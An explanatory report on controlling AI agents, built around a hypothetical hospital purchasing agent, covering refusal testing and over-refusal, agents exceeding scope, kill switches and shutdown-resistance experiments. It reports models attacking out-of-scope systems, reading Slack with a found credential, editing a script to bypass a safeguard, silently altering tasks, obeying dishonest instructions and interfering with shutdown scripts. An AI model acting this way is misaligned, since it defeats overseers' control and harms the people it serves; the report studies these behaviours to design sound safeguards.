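To train refusals, a provider collects harmful and harmless requests and has people or other models judge possible responses to them. It then adjusts the model to make the preferred responses more likely. The harmless requests matter as much as the harmful ones, because without them the model may learn to refuse any request that mentions a sensitive topic such as morphine, even a harmless one.

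Providers can also train a model to rank its sources of instructions. In one method that Surapani and colleagues describe, the organisation that configured the agent comes first, the user second, and outside text, such as a web page, last. A model that has learned this ranking well should ignore an instruction on a supplier's page to triple the order. But the model still has to work out where each piece of text came from, so this training also makes good behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

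The same model may refuse different requests from different users. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A regulator that tests only with a new, unflagged account will not find out how the model treats flagged users. If a model is open-weight, whoever runs it can also train away the provider's refusals.

### Why refusal tests need two numbers

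A useful test reports the share of harmful tasks that the agent completes and the share of legitimate tasks that it refuses. Both numbers are needed because an agent can get a perfect score on the first by refusing every task and on the second by refusing none.

Suppose the hospital tests two agents on 100 forbidden orders and 100 lawful orders that look suspicious, such as morphine for the pharmacy. Agent A completes two of the forbidden orders and refuses 30 of the lawful ones. Agent B completes five and refuses one. A regulator that saw only the results for forbidden orders would prefer Agent A, though a difference this small could be chance. The pharmacist would probably stop using Agent A and order by phone, where none of the agent's controls apply.

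According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), Hugging Face ran into guardrails when it used American models to analyse the July 2026 attack on its systems. It turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face's investigation was legitimate, but its questions probably resembled an attacker's. A refusal that drives a legitimate user to another model does not prevent any harm, and the first provider can no longer monitor the work.

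Counting refusals is harder for agents than for chatbots because an agent may refuse halfway through a task. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains that one common test marks a task as refused if a refusal appears at any point. If an agent buys morphine with a hospital's money and then refuses to falsify the accounts, the test counts a refusal even though the hospital has lost the money.

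An agent may also act without writing anything. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of how models decide whether to use tools, keeps turns that contain only a tool call in the total and counts them as having no written refusal. The study used GPT-4o to judge the responses, and had a Claude model rescore those of GPT-4.1 because OpenAI makes both GPT models. Three judges from different companies gave broadly similar results, such as harm rates of 78% with GPT-4o as the judge and 79% with Gemini on a sample of open models' responses. A regulator should ask for the same kind of cross-check when a provider uses its own model to grade its agent.

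### AgentHarm and its first results

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early test of refusals by agents. Researchers at the AI security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities wrote 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Variations with more or less detail brought the total to 440. Each task requires two to eight simulated tools, so an agent can "send" an email or a payment without affecting anyone.

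Every harmful task has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, the counterpart to ordering a forged passport is reporting a lost passport to a consulate. The harm score, from 0% to 100%, gives partial credit for each step the agent completes correctly. Fixed rules check most steps, such as whether the agent contacted the right person. A language model judges only narrow questions, such as whether an email is on topic.

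The first results, for requests with no attempt to disguise them, varied widely:

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.5% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% |

Andriushchenko and colleagues suggested that training models to refuse harmful questions in a chat did not fully carry over to tasks with tools. Adding a short instruction to refuse harmful requests raised refusals substantially, to 82.6% for GPT-4o and 32.7% for Mistral Large 2. People who set out to defeat trained refusals often succeed, so results for plainly worded requests are a best case.

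These models are now old, so their scores do not describe current agents. The design is still useful because it separates unwillingness from incompetence. An agent that tries to commit fraud but fills in the form wrongly gets a low harm score, and its successor may fill in the form correctly. In the tests, GPT-4o also sometimes appeared to comply but changed the task, for example by writing a post against self-harm when asked to encourage it. A hospital would want to know if its agent did this with an order, because the clerk might believe the original task was complete.

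The models almost never refused the harmless versions of the harmful tasks, but the researchers had worded those versions to avoid refusals. A lawful request that looks suspicious, such as the pharmacist's, would be a harder test. The benchmark also uses only English and gives the agent only one message from the user.

*SafeArena* (2025), which tests agents on safe and harmful website tasks, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 58% of direct harmful requests, compared with 85% on AgentHarm. A provider that quotes a single refusal rate should say which tasks produced it. A hospital that uses an agent for purchasing would learn more from testing it on 50 realistic purchasing requests than from a high score on a general benchmark.

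### Dishonest instructions to people and machines

A harmful request can be much less dramatic than an order for a forged passport. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on small-scale cheating. In the basic task, a person privately saw the result of a die roll and reported it, earning from one cent for a reported one to six cents for a six. Each person reported ten rolls and could earn more by lying.

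When people reported their own die rolls, about 95% were honest. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% were honest when they had to write an explicit rule for each number, and about half were when they chose example data to train the machine. When they only set a dial between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. The vague goal let people profit from cheating without explicitly telling the machine to cheat.

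The researchers then had people write instructions in ordinary language and gave them to human helpers and to four language models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. In a second task, participants reported earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions that called for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. The models carried out about 95% of them in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

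The study also tested three warnings. One was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, another stated that misreporting die rolls is dishonest, and the third was an explicit ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." The researchers placed each warning either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. The explicit ban at the end of the user's message worked best, but most models still cheated sometimes.

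This is awkward for a hospital, which would have to foresee each kind of dishonesty and add the right ban to every request. GPT-4 also responded to warnings better than the newer models did. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the newer models may have had more training to please users, but did not establish the cause.

The stakes were tiny and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to a current agent. The finding about people will probably hold for longer, because it depends on how an interface lets them give instructions. If a manager can tell the purchasing agent to "cut spending by 15%" without saying how, she can later claim she never asked it to mislead a supplier. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make such claims easy. The hospital could require her to state the permitted methods, such as changing brands or buying in bulk.

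Permission limits do little to stop an agent from lying. If a hospital's agent is allowed to report the number of gloves in stock, the software that checks its permissions will also let it report the wrong number. The hospital needs a different kind of check for this, such as accounting software that compares each entry with the supplier's invoice, which would catch a purchase of morphine recorded as gloves.

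### Harmful actions that nobody requested

A refusal is a response to a request. If a manager asks an agent to find cheaper gloves and the agent opens an account in a false name to get a new customer's discount, the model had no reason to refuse the request, because the harm came from the method the agent chose.

AISI looked for this kind of behaviour in GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes exercises in which the model's only instruction was to complete a cybersecurity test. Language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did affected a real system. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks to find out what the model would attempt without them.

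OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure was 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally attacked other systems after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

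Astra often asked for permission first, which the two earlier models never did. It received an automated instruction to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The hospital should therefore never accept an automatic message in place of the manager's consent. If approval is a one-off token that the payment software checks, a vague reply can't authorise an order, however the model interprets it.

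The 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the released product attacks anyone, because customers use Astra with its classifiers on and few of them ask it to carry out cybersecurity tests. AISI's main caveat is that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. However, AISI considers similar behaviour possible outside a simulation, and its *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of AISI's own evaluations.

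Other models have shown the same behaviour as Astra. In July, Axios reported that every model AISI had tested sometimes tried to cheat in cyber evaluations by taking an action that was out of scope or explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, however, Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. It still received 34, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket. In one case, the model used a credential it had found to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a script to get around a safeguard.

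Both results can be true, because a model may stay within its limits in ordinary office work and exceed them when its task is to break into systems. A provider's average over ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave on the rare task that matters most. The results may also soon be out of date. AISI has since published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but that study measures hacking ability with safeguards off and does not show whether the newer model stays within its limits.

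Permission limits suit this problem better than refusals, because they apply whether or not anyone requested the action. If the hospital's agent has no permission to open accounts, it can't open one in a false name. But the agent must not be able to bypass or remove the limits, as it might by finding another credential or editing the script that enforces them.

### What the law could require

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain uses of AI, whether or not a system is high-risk. The two bans most relevant to agents prohibit exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, and using manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. The European Commission states that complying with these bans may require safeguards in the design and development of agents where a banned practice is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

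Suppose a company's AI sales agent invents a medical emergency to get an elderly patient to buy an expensive monitor. Permission software would not stop this, because the agent has permission to talk to customers. The company needs a model that declines to manipulate people, a classifier that detects manipulation, or both. The Commission does not specify which safeguards are enough, so a regulator would have to judge them by their results.

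For high-risk systems, the law may also come to require limits outside the model. Nannini and colleagues say that one of the main cybersecurity challenges for agents is restricting their privileges outside the generative model. They expect any standard under Article 15 of the Act, which covers cybersecurity, to address how a system manages privileges. This is their interpretation of the Act, not a quotation from the draft standard.

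The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal, known as law-following AI, in which developers would build agents that refuse to break the law even when the people they work for order them to. An employee can refuse an illegal order and may be punished for obeying it, but an agent faces no punishment. The experiments by Köbis and colleagues give the proposal some support, since human helpers resisted dishonest instructions far more often than the models did.

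The main objection is that an act's legality often depends on facts the agent does not have. A morphine order may be lawful if the hospital holds a current licence but a crime if the licence has lapsed, and the two orders can look identical. An agent would fail at much of its work if it refused whenever it was unsure, but it would be easy to deceive if it accepted the user's word.

A narrower duty could meet much of this objection. It would require an agent to refuse when the illegality is clear from the information it has, as with a request to record morphine as gloves. When the answer depends on a missing fact, the agent would ask a person or consult a reliable record. For morphine, the payment software could check the hospital's licence before every order, so the model would not have to guess. This works for facts kept in a register, but not for questions such as whether a sales pitch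 is deceptive, on which lawyers may disagree even when they have all the facts.

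## Shutdown mechanisms: what has to stop, and whether agents comply

Some harmful actions will get past both the model's training and the hospital's permission limits, and someone then has to stop the agent. Closing its window on the clerk's screen is not enough, because an agent consists of several programs, often on different companies' machines. Some of its effects also continue after all of those programs have ended.

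### What has to end

The purchasing agent is off only when everything in this table has ended.

| What must end | What can continue otherwise | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Model inference, the computation that produces the model's text | The model keeps writing tool calls | The model provider, or whoever runs the scaffold |
| Running processes | A program that the agent wrote earlier keeps retrying an order without the model | Whoever runs the machine |
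| Sub-agents | They keep placing orders or contacting suppliers | Each company that hosts one |
| Credentials | Any surviving copy of the agent can still order and pay | The hospital, its identity provider and its bank |
| Scheduled jobs | A fresh agent starts at six the next morning | The hospital or the agent provider |
| Actions already sent | The supplier packs and ships the gloves | The supplier, the bank or whoever received a message |

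Developers can easily overlook something that has to be shut down. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work with the family of models responsible by 23 July, but it then found another version, which it stopped on 29 July.

### Stopping the purchasing agent, step by step

At 09:20 a clerk notices that the agent has placed five identical orders for gloves and is preparing a sixth. The hospital could respond in this order:

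1. **Close the payment route.** The purchasing manager sets the payment software to deny every order from the agent and its sub-agents. This takes seconds and also covers sub-agents that nobody has found yet.
2. **Revoke the credentials.** The hospital withdraws the tokens of the agent and all its sub-agents, freezes the payment card and changes the passwords of its supplier accounts.
3. **Disable anything that would restart the agent.** This includes the morning schedule. Many servers also restart a program automatically when it stops, because they treat the stop as a crash.
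4. **End the sub-agents and then the agent.** Staff first block the agent from starting new sub-agents, or it may replace each one they end. If they end the main agent first, its sub-agents may carry on without it.
5. **Save the evidence.** Staff copy the logs and the agent's memory before anyone wipes the machines.
6. **Deal with what has already gone out.** The clerk cancels the duplicate orders, asks the bank about pending payments and corrects any misleading emails.
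7. **Check that the agent is off.** Staff watch for new orders and attempts to use the old tokens. Because this agent starts every morning, they should watch for at least 24 hours.

The hospital revokes credentials before it ends processes because revoking them requires action in fewer places. Thirty sub-agents may be running on three companies' machines, but they all pay through one account. If staff need 20 seconds to find and end each sub-agent, the last one can keep ordering for ten minutes. If the hospital closes the account first, none of them can spend money, even if all thirty are still running.

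Ending a process also does not revoke the tokens it held. Another program with a copy of a token can use it until the token expires or the hospital revokes it.

Revoking an agent's credentials does not stop everything it can do. A supplier that relies on an earlier check may still accept a withdrawn token. An agent that has stolen the key that signs tokens can make itself new ones, as agents did at OpenAI in July, so the hospital would have to replace the key too. An agent that has already read patients' names can post them on a public website without any credential. To prevent that, the hospital has to cut the agent's network connection.

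Some companies sell this kind of shutdown as a product. JetStream Security's *The JetStream AI Kill Switch* (2026) describes a map that links each agent to its "entitlements", its rights to use particular models, data and tools. An operator can revoke one agent's entitlements while the other agents keep running. This is the vendor's own description, and the method depends on the map being complete. If the hospital's agent has found a password that is not on the map, revoking its listed entitlements will not stop it from using that password.

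### Measures short of a shutdown

The hospital will often want to limit a faulty agent without losing it altogether.

| Measure | Example at the hospital | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling, which limits how fast an agent can act | One order an hour instead of one a minute | One bad order can still do serious damage |
| Removing a capability | The agent can compare prices but not pay | Another tool may have the same effect |
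| Requiring approval for every order | The manager confirms each purchase until staff find the fault | She may stop reading the requests |
| Reverting to an earlier version | The agent provider restores last week's model or scaffold | The fault may lie elsewhere |

Removing the agent's ability to pay is probably the best first response to the duplicate orders. It stops the spending, and the clerk can still use the agent's price comparisons to order by phone.

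Reverting to an earlier model fixes a fault only if the new version introduced it. If the agent saved a false instruction from a supplier's page to its memory, the earlier model will read the same memory and may make the same mistake. The hospital would have to restore an earlier copy of the memory as well. If the model provider has retired the old version, the hospital can revert only if the provider makes it available again.

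Companies do not all mean the same thing by "kill switch". ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a feature that detects when triggers, the events that start an agent, fire too often. Depending on the mode, it only logs the activity, sends warning emails (the default), or disables the trigger on the third consecutive day of excess. This is reasonable for controlling costs, its main purpose. But a hospital's faulty purchasing agent could spend the entire budget on the first day, and in the default mode the feature would never stop it. A regulator should therefore ask what a kill switch does, how soon it acts and which mode the customer uses.

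### Half-finished work and rollback

An abrupt stop can itself do damage. Suppose the agent is moving a glove order from supplier A to a cheaper supplier B. If the hospital stops the agent after it has cancelled the order with A but before it has placed the new one with B, no gloves will arrive.

A database can avoid this by treating several changes as one transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. The two suppliers' websites do not share a database, so the hospital has to put the steps in a sensible order instead. If the agent orders from B before it cancels with A, an interruption between the two steps leaves the hospital with too many gloves, which is much better than too few. That is a safe state, meaning one the hospital can leave as it is until a person sorts it out.

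The safe state depends on the task. For a purchasing agent, it usually means placing no new orders and keeping existing ones. For software that controls a ventilator, stopping everything could kill the patient, so the safe state would be a simple fixed setting and an alarm.

The scaffold can record each task's progress outside the model. After a stop, ordinary software can then give the clerk a list of unfinished tasks, such as "cancelled with A, not yet ordered from B". The hospital could also give the agent a minute to finish its current step. A timer the agent cannot change should enforce that limit, because otherwise the agent decides when it stops.

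Rollback means undoing what the agent has already done. The hospital can easily correct an entry in its stock database, but it may have to pay a fee to cancel an order, and it can only ask the recipient of a misdirected email to delete it.

Rolling back a whole database can also destroy other people's work. If staff restore the stock database to its state at 09:00, they lose everything the clerks have entered since. Reversing only the agent's entries is safer, and is possible if the log shows which agent made each change.

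### The cost of delay

The number of actions that agents take before they stop is the number of agents, multiplied by the rate at which each acts, multiplied by the delay. If a company runs 700 agents that each take 10 actions a minute, and needs 30 minutes to stop them, the total is:

700 × 10 × 30 = 210,000 actions

| Delay | Actions before the stop |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | About 580 |
| 1 minute | 7,000 |
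| 30 minutes | 210,000 |
| 1 hour | 420,000 |

If one in a thousand of these actions does damage, a 30-minute delay allows 210 damaging actions, while a five-second delay probably allows at most one.

The delay in stopping an agent includes the time to notice the problem, alert someone, decide what to do and carry out the decision. A faster kill switch shortens only the last of these. A company could truthfully report that its switch works in two seconds even if staff take half an hour to decide to use it. A regulator should therefore ask for the time from the first harmful action to the last.

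Limits on total damage make a delay in shutting down an agent less dangerous. Under the hospital's limit, a faulty agent can spend at most €5,000 a day with each supplier without approval, no matter how long the manager is away.

### When a stop should be automatic

A person can safely control the stop if the hospital can bear the damage the agent does before they respond. Suppose the purchasing manager needs 30 minutes to see an alert and act on it. She will almost certainly be in time to stop a faulty agent that places one order a day. But an agent that places a €1,900 order every minute, with no daily limit, will have placed 30 orders worth €57,000 by the time she acts, so the hospital needs an automatic stop for it.

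An automatic stop has a cost too, because it will sometimes stop a healthy agent. It is worthwhile when:

p × H > (1 − p) × F

Here p is the probability that an alarm is real, H is the harm that an immediate stop prevents compared with waiting for a person, and F is the loss from a needless stop.

In the earlier example, about 1% of the monitor's alarms were real after one check and 48% after two. If a needless stop means only that a clerk orders gloves by phone, F might be €40. Stopping the agent after one check then has an expected benefit of 1% of €57,000, or €570, and an expected cost of about €40, so the hospital should let the first alarm stop the agent.

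If the same agent also orders supplies for surgery, a needless stop might postpone operations and cost €20,000. After one check, the expected cost of stopping is €19,800, far more than the benefit of €570. After the second check, the benefit rises to about €27,000 and the cost falls to about €10,000, so an automatic stop makes sense again. The hospital could also make false alarms cheaper by holding only suspicious orders and letting the surgical ones through.

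These figures are guesses, and a hospital's own figures would be too. The formula also leaves out attackers, who could learn what triggers the stop and plant it on a supplier's page to shut down the hospital's purchasing. For most agents, the best arrangement is probably a narrow automatic stop that holds payments and alerts a person, who decides whether to shut down the rest.

### What trading firms already have to do

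Financial regulators faced this problem long before AI agents, because a trading algorithm can place thousands of orders before a person has reviewed any of them. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires investment firms that use such algorithms to have a "kill functionality". In an emergency, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses.

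For this to work, the firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order. Similarly, the hospital must know which sub-agent placed each order to cancel one sub-agent's orders and keep the rest.

The regulation surrounds the kill function with other duties:

- **Monitoring.** Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must watch the algorithm in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event.
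- **Automatic limits.** The firm must block orders that exceed its limits on price, value or volume. After a set number of repeated executions, its system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.
- **Access to the switch.** Compliance staff must have either the kill function itself or constant contact with someone who has it.
- **Testing.** The firm must test algorithms away from live markets before using them. Every year it must check that its systems and controls, including the kill function, can cope with heavy stress, such as twice the highest number of messages in the past six months.

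The firm must also be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, which is the trading equivalent of a safe state.

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, shows what can happen when such controls are missing. According to an October 2013 order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician failed to copy new software to one of Knight's eight order-routing servers. On 1 August 2012, incoming orders activated an obsolete function still on that server. In about 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million.

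Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. One account that received the unwanted trades had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any software that could block orders.

Knight's staff also had no procedure for a serious incident, so they looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the obsolete function on those servers too and increased the losses. The SEC fined Knight $12 million under its market access rule.

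The hospital should therefore stop the agent before investigating it, and should not assume that reverting to an earlier version is safe. Even a late stop would have saved Knight a great deal. If its losses had built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million.

The precedent has limits. A trading firm deals with a small number of venues, each of which can find and cancel a waiting order within moments. An agent on the open web may deal with thousands of websites that have no common way to cancel anything. The kill function also does not reverse completed trades, just as the hospital cannot cancel gloves already on a lorry. But the trading rules show that, in addition to a switch, a regulator can require links between actions and their sources, fast alerts, automatic limits and yearly tests.

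### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button that allows them to "come to a halt in a safe state".

The provision sets no time limit and does not mention sub-agents, credentials or orders already sent. A button that stops the main agent and leaves thirty sub-agents running would arguably not comply, because the system has not halted, but a company could dispute whether the sub-agents are part of the system. The reference to a safe state is useful because it obliges the provider to decide what should happen to unfinished tasks. The European standards on human oversight could supply the missing detail.

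Under Article 26, a hospital that deploys a high-risk system must tell the provider and the authorities, and suspend its use of the system, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, this one probably does not cover the purchasing agent.

### OpenAI's plans for automated shutdown

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI told US Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui in a letter that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems* quotes the phrase from the letter, which Reuters had reviewed. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates the letter to 2 September, but Casar's reply (2026) refers to a response of 31 August. His office linked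 to the response on 2 September, according to Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

The letter describes something OpenAI was still building, and the company's public documents from August give a better picture of what it had. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in stages, from classifiers to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

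The rule rightly defaults to a pause when there is doubt. But if both steps each take the full 30 minutes, an hour passes before anyone has to act. In that hour, the 700 agents in the invented example would take 420,000 actions. The most serious alerts may well arrive much sooner, but OpenAI's published target does not guarantee it.

OpenAI is working on three improvements to its shutdown mechanisms. Its technical report on the incident describes tools that would let staff halt evaluations across the company by type of agent, workload or task. It also describes a system that would end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. This is a sensible compromise because people still make the decision if they respond in time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the final goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for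 severe issues".

The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of that used by the model activity it covers. The plans are mainly for OpenAI's own research and testing, and would do little for a hospital whose agent is ordering too many gloves. Those orders may look like ordinary shopping to OpenAI's monitors.

Outsiders cannot yet judge how well these shutdown mechanisms work. Casar called OpenAI's response insufficient partly because it did not include the logs he had requested, which would show how long each past stop took.

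### NVIDIA's Sentry

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, announced a different approach on 28 September 2026. Its Open Agent Safety Platform has two parts. OpenShell is open-source software that confines an agent to a workspace where it can use only the files, tools and websites the deployer has allowed. Sentry monitors the agent from a separate processor, the BlueField-4.

The Indian Express' *Amid calls for ‘pacing,’ a new Nvidia safety tool* (2026) explains that Sentry inspects an agent's requests and the responses to them, verifies identities and enforces rules on access to data and tools. If the agent tries to leave its workspace, Sentry can quarantine it. NVIDIA (2026) claims this takes milliseconds. Together, the 700 agents would take about one action every ten milliseconds.

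The speed figure comes from the vendor and measures how quickly Sentry responds to a violation it recognises. Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* points out that deployers have to write the rules themselves. If the hospital's rules allow orders from five suppliers and set no daily limit, nothing in them would cause Sentry to stop the agent from ordering gloves from one supplier all morning. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* fairly describes Sentry as a safety net and not a universal off switch.

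The separate processor is the most valuable part of the design. An agent that takes over its machine could disable a watchdog running there, but it would still have to break into a second device to disable Sentry. Sentry covers only agents on machines with that hardware, so it would not cover a sub-agent that another company runs elsewhere.

### The objection that a stop comes too late

This objection is correct for some harms. If an agent emails patients' names to a stranger, shutting it down a second later does not help those patients. Such actions need the manager's approval beforehand.

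Many other harms build up over time, so even a late stop prevents those that have not happened yet. Knight's first few trades alone would have been a nuisance, but the millions that followed nearly destroyed the company. At the hospital, fifty duplicate orders would do more harm than six. A late stop also gives investigators a stable record and prevents an attacker who has taken over the agent from using it again.

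The objection is therefore a good argument against relying on shutdown alone. It is a poor argument against having it.

### Users who depend on the agent

The second objection is that a shutdown can hurt the people the agent serves. If an agent has ordered a hospital's supplies for two years, the staff may no longer know the suppliers' phone numbers, and a shutdown on Friday evening could leave a ward without supplies by Sunday.

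A shutdown is more dangerous when it happens further up the supply chain. A hospital that stops its own agent affects only itself, but a model provider that switches off a model because of a fault at one customer takes it away from every other customer too. Providers should therefore be able to stop a single agent or cut off a single customer, and should switch off a whole model only when the fault is in the model itself.

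Sudden loss of access is already a political issue in the United States, where the government suspended two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) warns that companies and governments may switch to Chinese or other foreign models if they think American ones could be suddenly disrupted. An American regulator might find those foreign models harder to stop.

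A shutdown mechanism can be a target. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that kill switches built into chips create single points of failure that an adversary could exploit. NVIDIA sells the chips and has an interest in avoiding a kill-switch requirement, but the concern is legitimate. An attacker who controlled one master switch could stop agents at thousands of hospitals at once. NVIDIA distinguishes built-in kill switches from optional software that the user controls, and by that test Sentry is acceptable because the deployer sets its rules.

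The best way to deal with the hospital's dependence on its agent is to have a fallback, such as a week's stock of essential supplies, a printed list of suppliers and two clerks who regularly place orders by hand. A manager who knows that the wards will still have supplies is more likely to shut the agent down. The hospital needs a fallback even if nobody ever orders a shutdown, because the agent could also fail by accident. Regulators can include the fallback in shutdown drills.

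### Experiments on shutdown resistance

All of this assumes that the agent does not interfere. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested this assumption by giving models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut down the machine. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the script and went on to answer more problems.

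In its first tests, published in May 2025, Palisade explicitly instructed the models to allow the shutdown. Three OpenAI models sometimes interfered anyway: codex-mini in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. The models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied every time. When Palisade left out that instruction, the OpenAI models interfered more often. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro interfered in 9 of 100 runs and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3.

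In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda attributed this behavior to conflicting instructions, a simpler explanation than the wish to survive that many news reports inferred. The models had instructions to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied every time.

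This is strong evidence that conflicting instructions caused much of the behaviour in the first tests, but they do not explain all the later results. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues extended the work to 13 models and more than 100,000 runs, with clarified instructions. They found that resistance depended heavily on the wording, but some models still interfered with the shutdown when explicitly told not to, at rates of up to 97%. The models were also less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the standing instructions than in the user's message. This is worrying for a hospital, which would naturally put such a rule in the standing instructions.

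*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) disputes how much these experiments prove. It accepts that some current systems may resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of the results for the other 12 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates the claim that some models sometimes resist from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when this would lead to a catastrophe. The first does not establish the second, since a model that skips past a script to finish its maths problems may behave very differently when a person clearly explains why it has to stop.

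In a follow-up that Palisade reported in 2026, a language model controlled a robot dog. When the model saw a person press a shutdown button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot. Ten trials are too few to give a reliable rate. The test is more useful as an example of bad design, because the button worked through software that the model could change.

The dispute about why agents keep working after being told to stop matters to developers because the fix depends on the cause. If the cause is conflicting instructions, developers can fix much of the problem with clearer wording, but a learned tendency to finish tasks no matter what would need different training. The cause matters less to the hospital during the incident, since an agent that keeps ordering because it misunderstood the manager spends as much money as one that ignored her.

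### The off-switch game

Theorists had earlier asked whether a machine could have a reason to accept being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell modelled a robot that wants what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

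The purchasing agent could face the same choice over an unusual order. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that the order is worth €600 to the hospital and a 30% chance that it will cost the hospital €1,000. The manager knows which is true.

| Choice | Expected value to the hospital |
|---|---|
| Place the order at once | 0.7 × €600 − 0.3 × €1,000 = €120 |
| Switch itself off | €0 |
| Let the manager decide | 0.7 × €600 = €420 |

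Waiting is best because the manager lets the order through if it is good and stops it if it is bad. In general, if U is the uncertain value of the action and E means the expected value, then:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of leaving the decision to a person who always chooses correctly. It is never lower than the value of the agent's own best choice, so the agent has no reason to disable the switch.

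The result requires the agent to be uncertain, because an agent that is sure the order is good gains nothing by waiting. It also requires the person to be fairly reliable. If the manager is wrong half the time, waiting is worth only €60, and the agent does better by placing the order without her.

Developers could try to build agents that remain uncertain about what people want, which would be worthwhile. But nobody can currently verify that a large language model has this uncertainty, and a hijacked agent might be certain that it should buy 5,000 boxes of gloves. The game also shows that even a well-meaning agent may have a reason to avoid the switch if it considers its supervisor incompetent.

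A stop must therefore work without the agent's cooperation. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, said when presenting OpenShell that an agent "cannot be expected to fully police its own behavior". At the hospital, the manager's stop button should act directly on the payment software, the identity provider and the machines, instead of sending the agent a request to stop. It should do this through accounts that the agent cannot use, and the agent should have no permission to change the button's software. To confirm that the agent has stopped, the hospital should check its bank's and suppliers' records, because the agent's own report could be wrong.

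## What the 2026 incidents showed about these controls

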